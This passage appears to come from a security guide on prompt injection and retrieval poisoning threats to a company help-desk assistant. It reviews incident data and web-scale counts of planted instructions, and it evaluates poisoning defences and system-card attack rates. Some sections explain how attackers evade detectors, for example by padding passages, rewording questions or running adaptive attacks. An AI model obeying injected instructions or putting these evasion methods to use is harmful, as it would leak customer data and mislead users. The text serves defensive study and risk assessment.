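Databases of actual harm have a different weakness. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news articles, so it is more likely to include a chatbot's publicized mistake than an unpublicized leak from a company's ticket system. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* cites a count of 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents in the database in March 2026. The number of incidents is approximate because the database's editors sometimes group closely related events under one title, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).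 Many of the entries aren't attacks. The harms in the database included discrimination and misinformation when *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) linked 320 of its entries to AI vendors.

Even if these sources recorded every incident, they wouldn't give a rate, because nobody publishes how many assistants with access to private data companies run. A thousand thefts a year would be alarming if there were 10,000 such assistants, and much less so if there were ten million.

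### Why prompt injection has so few records

OWASP says fewer clean exploits reach a public database because "teams fight injection hard" (Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). This is plausible, since some recent models resist nearly all standard attacks.

However, the explanation fits this corpus poorly. Good defences reduce successful attacks, but the corpus mostly counts flaws, which researchers can also report in well-defended products. OWASP's case would be stronger if it had compared well-defended companies with poorly defended ones. Lambros and Wilson also give a different explanation for the low count for memory poisoning, which is that the threat is too new to have left a record. Each explanation is reasonable alone, but with a separate one for each low count, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the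 votes.

Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company (Constantin, 2026), and OWASP (2026) lists security vendors among the project's sponsors. These commercial interests don't make the explanation wrong, but they are a reason to want independent evidence for it.

Under-reporting is at least as likely a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, while developers keep their internal reports private. Victims may also not notice an attack, because a well-designed injection still gives the user a normal answer.

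New reporting rules will fill only part of this gap. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team about actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. Constantin notes that the law covers products, not how companies deploy agents. The maker of the help-desk software would have to report an exploited flaw in it, but a company that gave its assistant too much access would not have to report that under this law.

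Misclassification has the most direct evidence. An injection that leaks data could go under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or hidden context exposure (the leaking of a system's own instructions). Lambros and Wilson report that their models did poorly at separating injection from hidden context exposure and put too many records under information disclosure. One of the two researchers checked 1,200 records by hand and overruled the models' consensus on 553. When the two researchers applied the same method to 46 agent incidents that another OWASP team had collected, it reproduced only 26% of the labels.

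However, the ranking of categories by incident count correlated closely with the ranking in the hand-checked records (0.918 out of 1), so many of the errors may cancel out. The problem could also start earlier, when someone writes the report. Sarker and Imran (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories that mention language-model components because it was unclear whether ordinary vulnerability reports capture risks that arise from a model's behaviour.

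Injection attacks may also really be rare. A thief who wants a company's customer list can still send staff a fake login page, which doesn't require guessing what an assistant will retrieve. Incident records don't show whether attacks are rare or victims seldom notice them, but counts of attempts help a little.

### Attempts on the open web

The best count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), none of whom lists an affiliation with a security vendor. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public crawl from October 2025, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 hidden or visible instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

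The site's own operator had placed 80.6% of these instructions, and contributors such as people posting job adverts had placed 17.6%, so most weren't attacks by strangers. Only 220 (1.8%) were in comments and other user posts, the closest equivalent to a customer's email to the help desk. A wider set of 15,387 instructions, which includes results from two other search services, contained about 4,000 meant to protect a site's content from AI, about 3,000 meant to detect bots, and about 1,500 meant to manipulate somebody's reputation. The most common template was just a request for random numbers.

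Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure.

An agent that reads 1,000 random web pages a day would come across a page with such instructions about every four months and, at the 8% rate, obey one about every four years. Most of these instructions would be a nuisance at worst. But a search for known phrases misses carefully worded attacks, and an attacker with a particular target won't wait for an agent to find the page by chance.

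According to *awesome ai agent attacks*, a public list of incidents, Google reported a 32% rise in malicious pages of this kind between November 2025 and February 2026, based on two to three billion crawled pages a month. Google sells AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the threat. The percentage also means little without a starting number, since a rise from 100 pages to 132 would give the same figure as a rise from 1 million to 1.32 million.

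### Detections and campaigns

Check Point, which sells security products, reports a much higher figure. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the company found that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all prompts it observed.

A detection may be a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200, about half of these detections would be mistakes. The rise could reflect more attacks, but also an updated detector, companies testing their own defences, or more customers using agents that read outside text. The figure doesn't show how many of the flagged instructions a model obeyed.

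Confirmed campaigns against agents are much harder to find. Claw Times summarises an OWASP round-up of eight incidents from early 2026. In one, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data. The harm was serious, but the attackers were using the model as a tool, so the case gives no reason to raise estimates of how likely indirect injection is.

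Other well-known cases are demonstrations. In December 2025 the security company Aikido disclosed a weakness called PromptPwnd in software-building pipelines that use AI agents. According to SmarterArticles, an Aikido researcher showed that text in a public bug report could make an agent in a Google project leak access keys, and Google fixed the problem within four days. This is good evidence that such an attack can succeed, but it doesn't show how many people try it.

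SmarterArticles also cites Check Point's claim that attackers now plant configuration files that agents load and trust in later sessions, but the claim doesn't include a number of victims. The clearest campaign against ordinary assistants is still the one Microsoft reported, which planted recommendations. Its success rate is unknown.

### What to enter for likelihood

None of these figures supports an annual probability, so a company that entered "3% a year" for a stolen support thread would be inventing the number. A rough score with a range is easier to justify. The records fit the earlier likelihood score of 3 or 4 out of 5 for a hostile email that makes the assistant send out another customer's thread. There are too few confirmed cases to justify a 5, and choosing a 1 or 2 would mean treating missing reports as evidence of safety.

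The company's own exposure is a better guide to likelihood than the public counts. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes OWASP's 2026 text on support tickets. An outsider can plant text in a ticket, which an assistant then acts on with its user's greater access. The assistant's capabilities matter just as much. OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in its ranking. This category covers agents with too many tools, permissions or freedoms, and Invicti reports that the votes and the records match unusually closely on it.

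For deliberate attacks on the help desk, reasonable starting scores might be:

| Who can write to what the assistant reads | What the assistant can do | Likelihood of harm (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| A few trained editors | Answer questions | 1 |
| Any employee | Answer questions | 2 |
| Employees and customers | Draft replies that a person must approve | 2 |
| Employees and customers | Read other customers' threads and send replies unaided | 3–4 |

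These scores are rough judgements. The approval step doesn't reduce the number of attempts, but it makes each one less likely to end in a leak, provided the reviewer reads the drafts. The company should revise the score as soon as the assistant gets a new tool or source of documents, without waiting for an incident. Honest mistakes need a separate score, because outdated wiki pages are probably more common than planted ones.

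A company can also collect its own evidence by checking a random sample of its emails. If n emails contain no hostile instructions, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding none in 3,000 emails would put the share below about one in 1,000, which still allows for up to 50 hostile emails a year at a help desk that receives 50,000. The check should cover the raw text of each message, since about 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display.

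## Protecting the corpus and the retrieval step

The help desk's likelihood scores depend heavily on who can add or change the material the assistant reads. A company can restrict what enters the corpus, limit which passages can be retrieved for a user's question, and check the retrieved passages before the model answers. Each of these controls can also discard legitimate documents, and automatic detectors discard more of them than their headline results suggest.

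### Checks at intake

A source allowlist lists the sources the indexing software will accept documents from. It takes little effort and blocks anything that arrives by another route, but a useful corpus usually needs some sources that many people can write to. If the help desk accepted only pages by the network and billing teams, it would lose the rest of the wiki and the email archive. One compromise is to archive only the employee's final reply and leave out the customer's words. An outsider could then get text into the archive only if an employee copied it.

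A provenance record lists who wrote a document, when, through which channel, and who approved it. The record must stay attached to each passage after the software splits the document, and it must come from the login system or mail server because an attacker can write anything in the text. AuthChain's documents, for instance, claim institutional backing, which the recorded author would contradict. CorruptRAG's documents claim to be more recent than others, which is harder to disprove because a planted page usually is the newest.

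Digital signatures make the record harder to forge. When the network team approves a page, the team's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text. The indexing software checks the signature with the matching public key and rejects the page if even one character has changed since approval. The signature proves who approved the text and that it is unaltered, but an approved page with an outdated VPN address would still pass because the check doesn't cover accuracy.

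Content screening examines the text itself, and a simple first step is to remove anything a human reader wouldn't see. Khodayari and colleagues found most of the instructions to AI systems on web pages in such hidden text. Another common check is perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of documents from NQ. Unaltered documents scored 143, and documents with strings optimised against a retriever called Contriever scored 989. Documents with the target question pasted in scored 119, and documents reworded by a trained language model scored 74. A perplexity filter would catch the documents with optimised strings but miss the other two kinds, because they scored lower than the unaltered documents.

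### Permission checks at query time

Each passage should carry the access list of the document it came from. When someone asks a question, the software identifies them and searches only the passages they are allowed to read. The check has to use the identity of the person asking, because the assistant's own account can often read everything.

Searching only the passages a user is permitted to see avoids losing results to filtering. If the software instead retrieves the top five passages and then removes the forbidden ones, a customer whose question resembles four other customers' threads is left with one passage. The access lists in the vector database can be out of date, for example when an employee has just changed teams, so it is worth rechecking permissions for the few retrieved passages in the system they came from.

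These checks mainly protect confidentiality, but they also limit who can be affected by a planted document. If the assistant retrieves a customer's archived threads only for that customer and for staff, a hostile thread can't affect other customers. It can still affect staff, whose questions run with greater access. Permission checks alone also didn't stop EchoLeak.

A company can also use provenance to limit which sources the assistant uses for a given subject. If the assistant answered questions about logins only from pages signed by the network team, it would not use the false VPN page, however highly that page ranked. This works only if the software classifies the question as one about logins, and somebody has to maintain the rules, so it suits a short list of dangerous subjects better than the whole corpus.

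### Looking for odd text

Malicious documents can pass the intake checks, so many researchers have built filters for the retrieval step. RAGPart and RAGMask check for documents that rank high because of a small part of their text.

RAGPart splits every document into N fragments, embeds each one, and averages the embeddings of every possible group of k fragments. With N = 5 and k = 3, each document gets ten embeddings, one for each group. The retriever runs a separate search for each group and returns the documents that appear most often in the results. A planted string is usually in only one or two fragments, so averaging dilutes it. RAGMask works on the results of an ordinary search. It hides a short stretch of each document at a time and recomputes the similarity score. If the score drops sharply, RAGMask deletes those words and ranks the document again.

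In the tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues, an attacker took documents irrelevant to a question and altered them so that the retriever would return them. The hardest of the four attacks used a trained language model to reword the documents. On NQ, the table shows how often the retriever returned at least one poisoned document under this attack, and how often it returned at least one good document when there was no attack:

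| Retriever | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, RAGPart | Poisoned, RAGMask | Good, no defence | Good, RAGPart | Good, RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91% | 6% | 8% | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 79% | 3% | 8% | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 81% | 7% | 4% | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE Large | 70% | 5% | 7% | 69% | 49% | 59% |

RAGPart and RAGMask stop most of the attacks, but they also make retrieval much less accurate. With the ANCE retriever, RAGPart found a good document for only 18% of questions, about a third of the original rate. RAGMask seems to reduce accuracy less, but the published results list ten-token masks for the attack tests and one-token masks for the tests without an attack, so the two sets of figures may come from different settings.

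More importantly, neither defence is meant to catch a false document that is on topic. "The capital of France is Berlin" matches a question about the capital of France well, and no part of it unduly affects the score. Pathmanathan and colleagues say that nothing at the retrieval stage can recognise such a document as poisoned. RAGPart and RAGMask might therefore help against a hostile instruction with a short string attached to get it retrieved, but they would do little about the false VPN page.

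### Looking for suspicious groups

An attacker who plants several documents for one question tends to make them alike, because they all support the same false answer. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, use this similarity as the warning sign. Their filter retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and sorts the rest into clusters by the distance between their embeddings. Each cluster of three or more passages gets a score:

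suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) × compactness

The filter removes the cluster with the highest score. With five planted documents per question and Llama 2 13B as the answering model, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 77% to 6% on HotpotQA, from 80% to 2% on NQ and from 87% to 8% on MS-MARCO. With GPT-4o, the rates started lower, at 23% to 40%, and fell to between 0% and 8%.

Jiao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the filter. The success rate was 6% when the attacker divided the five passages into two distinct groups, and 23% when the attacker could use feedback from the filter to choose passages that were less alike. Without a defence, it was 77%.

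The rule about cluster size leaves a larger gap, because CorruptRAG and AuthChain need only one planted document, and one document can't form a cluster of three. The filter can also remove honest passages because they are similar. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages to an unpoisoned corpus, the filter removed 35.6% of the honest passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. If a help desk explains its refund policy on a wiki page and in a dozen similar emails, the filter could remove all of them.

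Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, start from nearly the opposite assumption. Their system retrieves 50 passages. The first layer clusters them using a different embedding model from the retriever's and keeps the largest cluster. The second removes passages whose opening words closely match the question. An optional third layer uses a language model to check whether each passage contradicts the model's existing knowledge. With GPT-3.5 and the first two layers, the success rate of a PoisonedRAG-style attack fell from 67% to 3% on NQ, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO.

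GuardRAG removes a tight group of agreeing passages, while TRIS keeps the biggest group. Each method suits the conditions of its own test. GuardRAG was tested with up to five poisoned passages among ten, where the attacker's group could easily dominate, and TRIS was tested with five among 50. A company doesn't know in advance whether poisoned passages will dominate the results for a given question.

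When attackers reworded the question instead of copying it, the second layer of TRIS caught almost nothing, and the attack success rate on NQ was 32%. Running the third layer on every question lowered the rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. That layer relies on the model's prior knowledge and keeps any passage it can't judge. A model with no prior knowledge of a company's VPN address would therefore keep the false page.

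### The base-rate problem

Suppose a corpus has a million passages, of which 100 are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of poisoned passages while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 0.01 × 999,900, or about 10,000, false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The detector is good by most standards, but nearly all its alarms are false because nearly all the passages are legitimate. Someone who spent five minutes on each alarm would need more than 800 hours to find 95 malicious passages.

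Provenance records offer an easier remedy than improving the detector. If the company knows that only 10,000 of the passages could have come from outsiders, it can run the detector on those alone. If all 100 poisoned passages are among them, it gets 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about half are real. An insider may be responsible instead, but checking the passages outsiders could have written is still a sensible place to start.

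A filter on retrieved passages drops whatever it flags without human review, and it runs on every question, including the great majority that no attacker has targeted. If it wrongly flags 1% of legitimate passages and each question retrieves ten, about 10% of questions lose at least one legitimate passage, assuming the errors are independent. If it wrongly flags 5%, about 40% of questions do. Losing one passage often does no harm, because others contain the same information, but it matters when only one page has the answer.

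### Good rankings and bad decisions

A filter usually gives each passage a suspicion score and removes passages that score above a threshold. Researchers often summarise the filter's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC does not measure whether the threshold is in the right place.

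Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, showed how misleading this omission can be. They ran ten defences on the same retrieved passages from four corpora, covering general knowledge, medicine, finance and law. On the medical corpus, their own trained detector at first missed none of PoisonedRAG's passages. They then padded the poisoned passages with shuffled words to match the length of clean ones. The detector's AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages at the threshold it used. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean passages would have missed 32%.

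The detector had learned to treat short passages as poisoned, a pattern that held in its training data but that an attacker can easily avoid by making passages longer. The first stage of TrustRAG, an existing defence, removes groups of very similar passages. It failed in much the same way, going from missing no poisoned passages to missing 82.7% of them. Resetting a threshold using only honest passages helped the trained detector a little. When the padding was ordinary sentences, its miss rate fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, while the share of honest passages it wrongly flagged rose by about 1.5 percentage points.

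Sometimes the ranking fails too. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the target question from the start of each of PoisonedRAG's original NQ passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them. RAGuard, a published filter that the researchers rebuilt, missed 19% of the passages with the question and 76% without it, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. A trivial program that only checked whether a passage contained the question did better than RAGuard on the original passages, missing none of them and wrongly flagging 2.5% of clean ones. It missed 88% of the poisoned passages after the question was deleted.

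This casts doubt on a good deal of published work. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 evaluations of defences. Eight definitely used poisoned passages that contained the target question, and five used passages with a telltale length or repetition. Twelve didn't report how many legitimate passages the defence wrongly flagged at its threshold. When Kumar and Sahaym measured this, TrustRAG's first stage wrongly flagged an average of 24% of legitimate passages across the four corpora, and a filter that looks for contradictions between passages wrongly flagged 42%.

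Their own study is small, with 40 test questions per corpus and at most about 34,000 documents in each. They also rebuilt most of the defences, and an error in an early version of one made it look far worse than it was. However, they ran the released code of TrustRAG and another filter on the original PoisonedRAG passages, which produced one result that doesn't depend on their rebuilt versions. TrustRAG removed 99% of the poisoned passages among the top five. But on 86 of the 100 questions all five passages were poisoned, and on 84 TrustRAG left the model with nothing to read, because a filter can't restore the true evidence that poisoned passages displaced.

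### Answering from each passage separately

Filters will miss some poisoned passages, so another approach limits how much a few of them can change the final answer. The system gives the model one passage at a time, then combines its answers. Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced this approach for RAG in 2024 with RobustRAG.

The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose ten passages vote 9 to 1 for the correct VPN address. An attacker who replaces three of the nine with false ones can at worst make it 6 to 4, so the correct answer still wins. Replacing four can force a 5–5 tie. In general, if the leading answer has a votes and its rival has b, the result survives the replacement of r passages as long as

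r < (a − b) / 2

A certificate proves, for a particular question, that no attacker who controls at most r of the retrieved passages can change the result, whatever the planted text says. This is much stronger than a test against known attacks, because it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. RobustRAG combines keywords or next-word probabilities instead of whole answers, since free-text answers rarely match exactly, but the reasoning is similar.

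The guarantee depends on the attacker controlling few of the *retrieved* passages. An attacker with only a small share of the corpus can still control most of them if the planted documents all rank at the top. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested RobustRAG with five retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 8B and a mixture of attacks. On NQ, the attacks succeeded 15% of the time with one planted document per question, 40% with three and 58% with five. The certificate also protects the result of the vote even when it is wrong, for example when most honest pages give an outdated address.

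The method also assumes that several passages can each answer the question alone. If an employee asks whether contractors can use the VPN on an old laptop, and one page covers contractors while another covers laptops, neither page gives an answer by itself, so there is nothing useful to vote on. HotpotQA consists of questions like this. Without any attack, RobustRAG cut GPT-4o's accuracy on HotpotQA from 81% to 43%, compared with a fall from 82% to 71% on NQ and from 91% to 80% on MS-MARCO. It also called the model 11 times per question and took 3.4 times as long as ordinary RAG.

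### Certificates for a filter

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, try to keep a guarantee while letting the model read several passages together. They measure how each passage shifts a separate model's internal representation of the question. After subtracting the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, they find the geometric median of the remaining shifts, the point with the smallest total distance to them all. A few extreme passages can move a geometric median much less than an average. The filter drops passages whose shifts point away from the median or from their neighbours, and passes on at most half of the retrieved passages.

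Under their theorem, the method keeps no poisoned passages if fewer than half the retrieved passages are poisoned, the honest ones agree closely, and every poisoned passage is far enough from every honest one in the second model's representation. A company can't check the last condition without already knowing which passages are poisoned. The vote's certificate requires no assumption about what false text looks like, so it is the stronger guarantee where it applies.

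In practice the filter did well when poison was scarce. With one poisoned passage among ten and Llama 3.1 8B answering, the results against PoisonedRAG were:

| | Accuracy, no attack: NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Attack success: NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78% | 76% | 86% | 38% | 51% | 32% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 55% | 79% | 6% | 23% | 6% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 61% | 72% | 3% | 6% | 5% |

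RobustRAG's 23% on HotpotQA is probably because few of the other nine passages could answer the question alone, which left few correct votes against the one malicious passage. RAGSentinel lost less accuracy there, but with this model it still lost 15 percentage points, and it lost 14 on MS-MARCO, where one passage is usually enough. Discarding half the passages can therefore reduce accuracy considerably even on simple questions, though the losses were smaller with the other two models tested.

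On NQ, RAGSentinel took about a second per question with Mistral 7B, compared with half a second with no defence and about three seconds for RobustRAG. Attackers who knew how it worked but couldn't query the second model raised their success rate only slightly, for example from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. When four or more of the ten passages were poisoned, attacks succeeded more often than the system answered correctly. Quan and colleagues leave open what would happen if an attacker could query the second model, which matters because the default one is freely available.

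### Choosing passages with a graph

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, treat the choice of passages as a problem about a network. The system gets a short answer from each passage and discards passages that yield none. Another model then scores how far each pair of answers agree (M) or contradict each other. Every passage i also gets a score S for being kept, which is higher if it ranks well and agrees with the others, and a score F for being dropped, which is higher if it contradicts passages that many others support. The system sets y to 1 for passages it keeps and 0 for those it drops, choosing the combination with the lowest total cost:

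cost = Σᵢ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The first sum penalizes keeping contradicted passages and dropping supported ones, and the second penalizes keeping only one of two passages that agree. Minimizing their total is equivalent to splitting a network in two by cutting the links with the smallest total weight, a problem that computers can solve exactly and quickly.

RADAR's exact solution guarantees that the system finds the best choice according to its own scores, but not that it can withstand any particular number of poisoned passages. If most of the retrieved passages support the attacker's answer, that answer gets the high scores. Comparing passages for contradictions can also flag honest ones. The other filter that does this wrongly flagged 42% of honest passages in Kumar and Sahaym's tests. RADAR may do better because it also weighs agreement.

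Its most distinctive feature is for sources that change, such as the web. RADAR adds its previous answer to the network as an extra node. If π is the earlier confidence in that answer and L is how strongly the new passages support it, the updated confidence is

πL / [πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)]

With π = 0.8 and L = 0.3, the result is 0.63. One batch of mostly contradictory passages weakens the old answer without overturning it, so an attacker would have to keep the planted documents in place for longer. But a real change of VPN address would also take longer to be accepted, and if the first answer was false, the system starts with a false memory.

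RADAR, by Chen and colleagues, shares some of RobustRAG's weakness on questions that need several documents. A passage that holds half of an answer may yield no answer when read alone, and RADAR then discards it before building the network. Unlike plain voting, however, RADAR lets the model read the surviving passages together.

### Using separate answers to search again

ShieldRAG also gets an answer from each passage separately, but it then uses each answer to search the corpus again, leaving out the passages that produced the answers. A model then removes unsupported claims from the new passages and combines the rest with its own knowledge.

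Wei and colleagues tested ShieldRAG using Llama 3.1 8B, with five planted documents per question from a mixture of attacks. The attack success rate was 5% on NQ, 10% on MS-MARCO and 14% on HotpotQA. Without an attack, accuracy was at least as high as with ordinary RAG on all three. In a separate run on HotpotQA, the success rate rose from 20% to 27% when attackers rewrote their documents to get past ShieldRAG's first filter. Wei and colleagues didn't test attackers who could see the final answers or plant documents for the second search. ShieldRAG calls the model nine times per question on average and takes nearly five times as long as ordinary RAG.

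These results probably overstate how well ShieldRAG works, since GPT-4o answered 82% to 94% of the test questions correctly without any documents. In one case study, the second search found no passage that answered the question, and the model answered from memory. Removing the step that draws on the model's own knowledge raised the attack success rate with Llama on NQ from 5% to 14%. A help desk answering questions about its own systems would get little help from the model's own knowledge, and if the false VPN page were the only one on the subject, the second search would find nothing to contradict it.

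### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Some false documents will get past all of these defenses, and the company will first learn of them from a wrong answer. Tracing a wrong answer to its source is easier than screening documents because there are fewer passages to check. If the system logged which passages it gave the model, an investigator who hears that the assistant sent someone to a fake login page has perhaps five to check, and at least one of them is probably bad.

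The investigator can ask the question repeatedly, leaving out a different passage each time. If the false address disappears, the missing passage is responsible. This fails when two planted passages give the same false address, because removing one leaves the other in place, so the investigator should also try each passage alone. With five passages, that makes ten runs. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so each run may need repeating. If no passage produces the false address, the cause may be something else, such as the assistant's memory.

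Tools such as RAGForensics and RAGOrigin automate this. According to the survey by Kumar and Sahaym, the evaluations of both tools report how often they wrongly flag clean passages, which many evaluations of filters don't. But both evaluations used poisoned passages that contained the target question. In RAGOrigin's data, all 500 poisoned texts contained it and none of the 9,500 clean ones did, so a plain text search could have separated them perfectly. It is therefore uncertain how well either tool would trace a poisoned page that doesn't repeat the question verbatim.

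Once the company has found the document, it should remove it from the index but keep a copy as evidence where the retriever can't reach it. It can use the provenance record to find what else the same account submitted. It should also remove any other copies, including archived replies that repeat the false address and notes the assistant saved from the document. The company can check the retrieval log to see who else received the passage and may need a warning.

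Removing the page can still leave the original question without a good answer. If the attacker succeeded because the wiki had no clear page about VPN passwords, the network team should write one, and someone should ask the question again in several wordings to see what the assistant retrieves.

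## Making agents resist injected instructions and limiting the damage

Controls on the corpus do little about a new email, because the help-desk assistant opens it directly with a mail tool instead of finding it through search. The company can try to make the model less likely to follow hostile instructions in such text, and it can restrict what the assistant is able to do if the model follows them anyway. Models have become much harder to fool since 2025, but no developer can promise that a particular malicious email will fail. Restrictions can give firmer guarantees, but they also block some of the assistant's legitimate work.

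### Marking outside text

The easiest measure is to show the model which text came from outside. In spotlighting, the software puts markers around each email or web page, or encodes its characters, before the model reads it. In sandwich prompting, the software repeats the user's request after the outside text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that such methods generally rely on behaviour the model has learned, so they offer no hard guarantee.

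Markers around pasted text have reduced accidental confusion, such as models mistaking a user's stray remark for part of that text. They help less against an attacker, because they are tokens in the same stream and the model can still follow instructions placed between them.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to weigh an instruction by its source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text returned by a tool has no authority. The training examples include conflicting instructions, such as a request to summarise an email that contains a different instruction, and training favours responses that follow the higher-ranking source.

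*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports a small experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. On the easiest AgentDojo tasks, the attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.9% after fine-tuning, and to zero after further training on pairs of better and worse responses. The share of users' tasks that the model completed under attack also rose slightly, from 25% to 28%. Because the model still failed at most of these tasks, the experiment is weak evidence about more capable agents.

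### Detectors

A detector is usually a separate, smaller model that reads outside text before the agent does and flags or removes anything that looks like an injected instruction. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors and six other defences against AgentDojo's standard attack and against attacks adapted to each defence based only on whether earlier attempts had worked.

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than standard ones against three detectors. The success rate rose from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI. With no defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time, so the detectors still made them less successful. On every model, PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced by a quarter to a half the share of ordinary tasks completed, because they removed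 harmless text that the agent needed.

The detectors did worst when the user let outside text decide what the agent should do, such as by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. PIGuard let through 54.2% of the adaptive attacks on such tasks, compared with 17.3% when the request specified everything. An attacker can add an item to a to-do list without it looking like an injected instruction, because every item on the list is an instruction. A help desk that tells its assistant to "deal with the support inbox" makes the same kind of request.

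### What has improved since 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, including marking and training methods, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

The models themselves have improved since then. Developers report their safety tests of a new model in a system card, and several recent cards give attack success rates for prompt injection. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from its *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

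| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
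| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Indirect attacks by OpenAI's own attacking model | Average per attempt | 3.77% |

The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is the clearest sign of progress, since both figures come from the same test with the same number of attempts. Later models seem to have kept the gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the smaller Claude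 Haiku 5.5 has also improved at ignoring such commands.

As in CAISI's tests, repeating an attack helped less than it would have if each attempt had been independent, but an attacker who could send 100 emails to Opus 4.5 still had a better than even chance of succeeding.

Even if the 129 web browsing scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%. The scenarios are not a random sample of what attackers will try next.

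### Why system cards are hard to compare

The table's figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from different tests, so they don't show which model is safer. Opus 5's 2.0% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts by Gray Swan succeeds, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% is an average over single attempts by a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses. The attackers also differ, and the same model looks worse against a stronger one. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's percentages do not measure the probability of a breach in a working product.

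The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 never failed in the restricted coding environment, but it failed most of the time over 200 attempts when it operated a computer through its screen. The help desk's assistant reads emails and calls tools, so neither figure applies to it directly. Safeguards outside the model also cut Opus 4.6's failure rate from 78.6% to 57.1%, whereas Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

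Developers also report different measures. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, notes that OpenAI's June card for GPT-5.6 gave Sol a robustness score of 1.000 for connectors and 0.910 for function calls. If a robustness score is the share of attacks that fail, the function-call score would mean that 9% of attacks succeed, more than twice the 3.77% that the August update reports for the same model on a different test.

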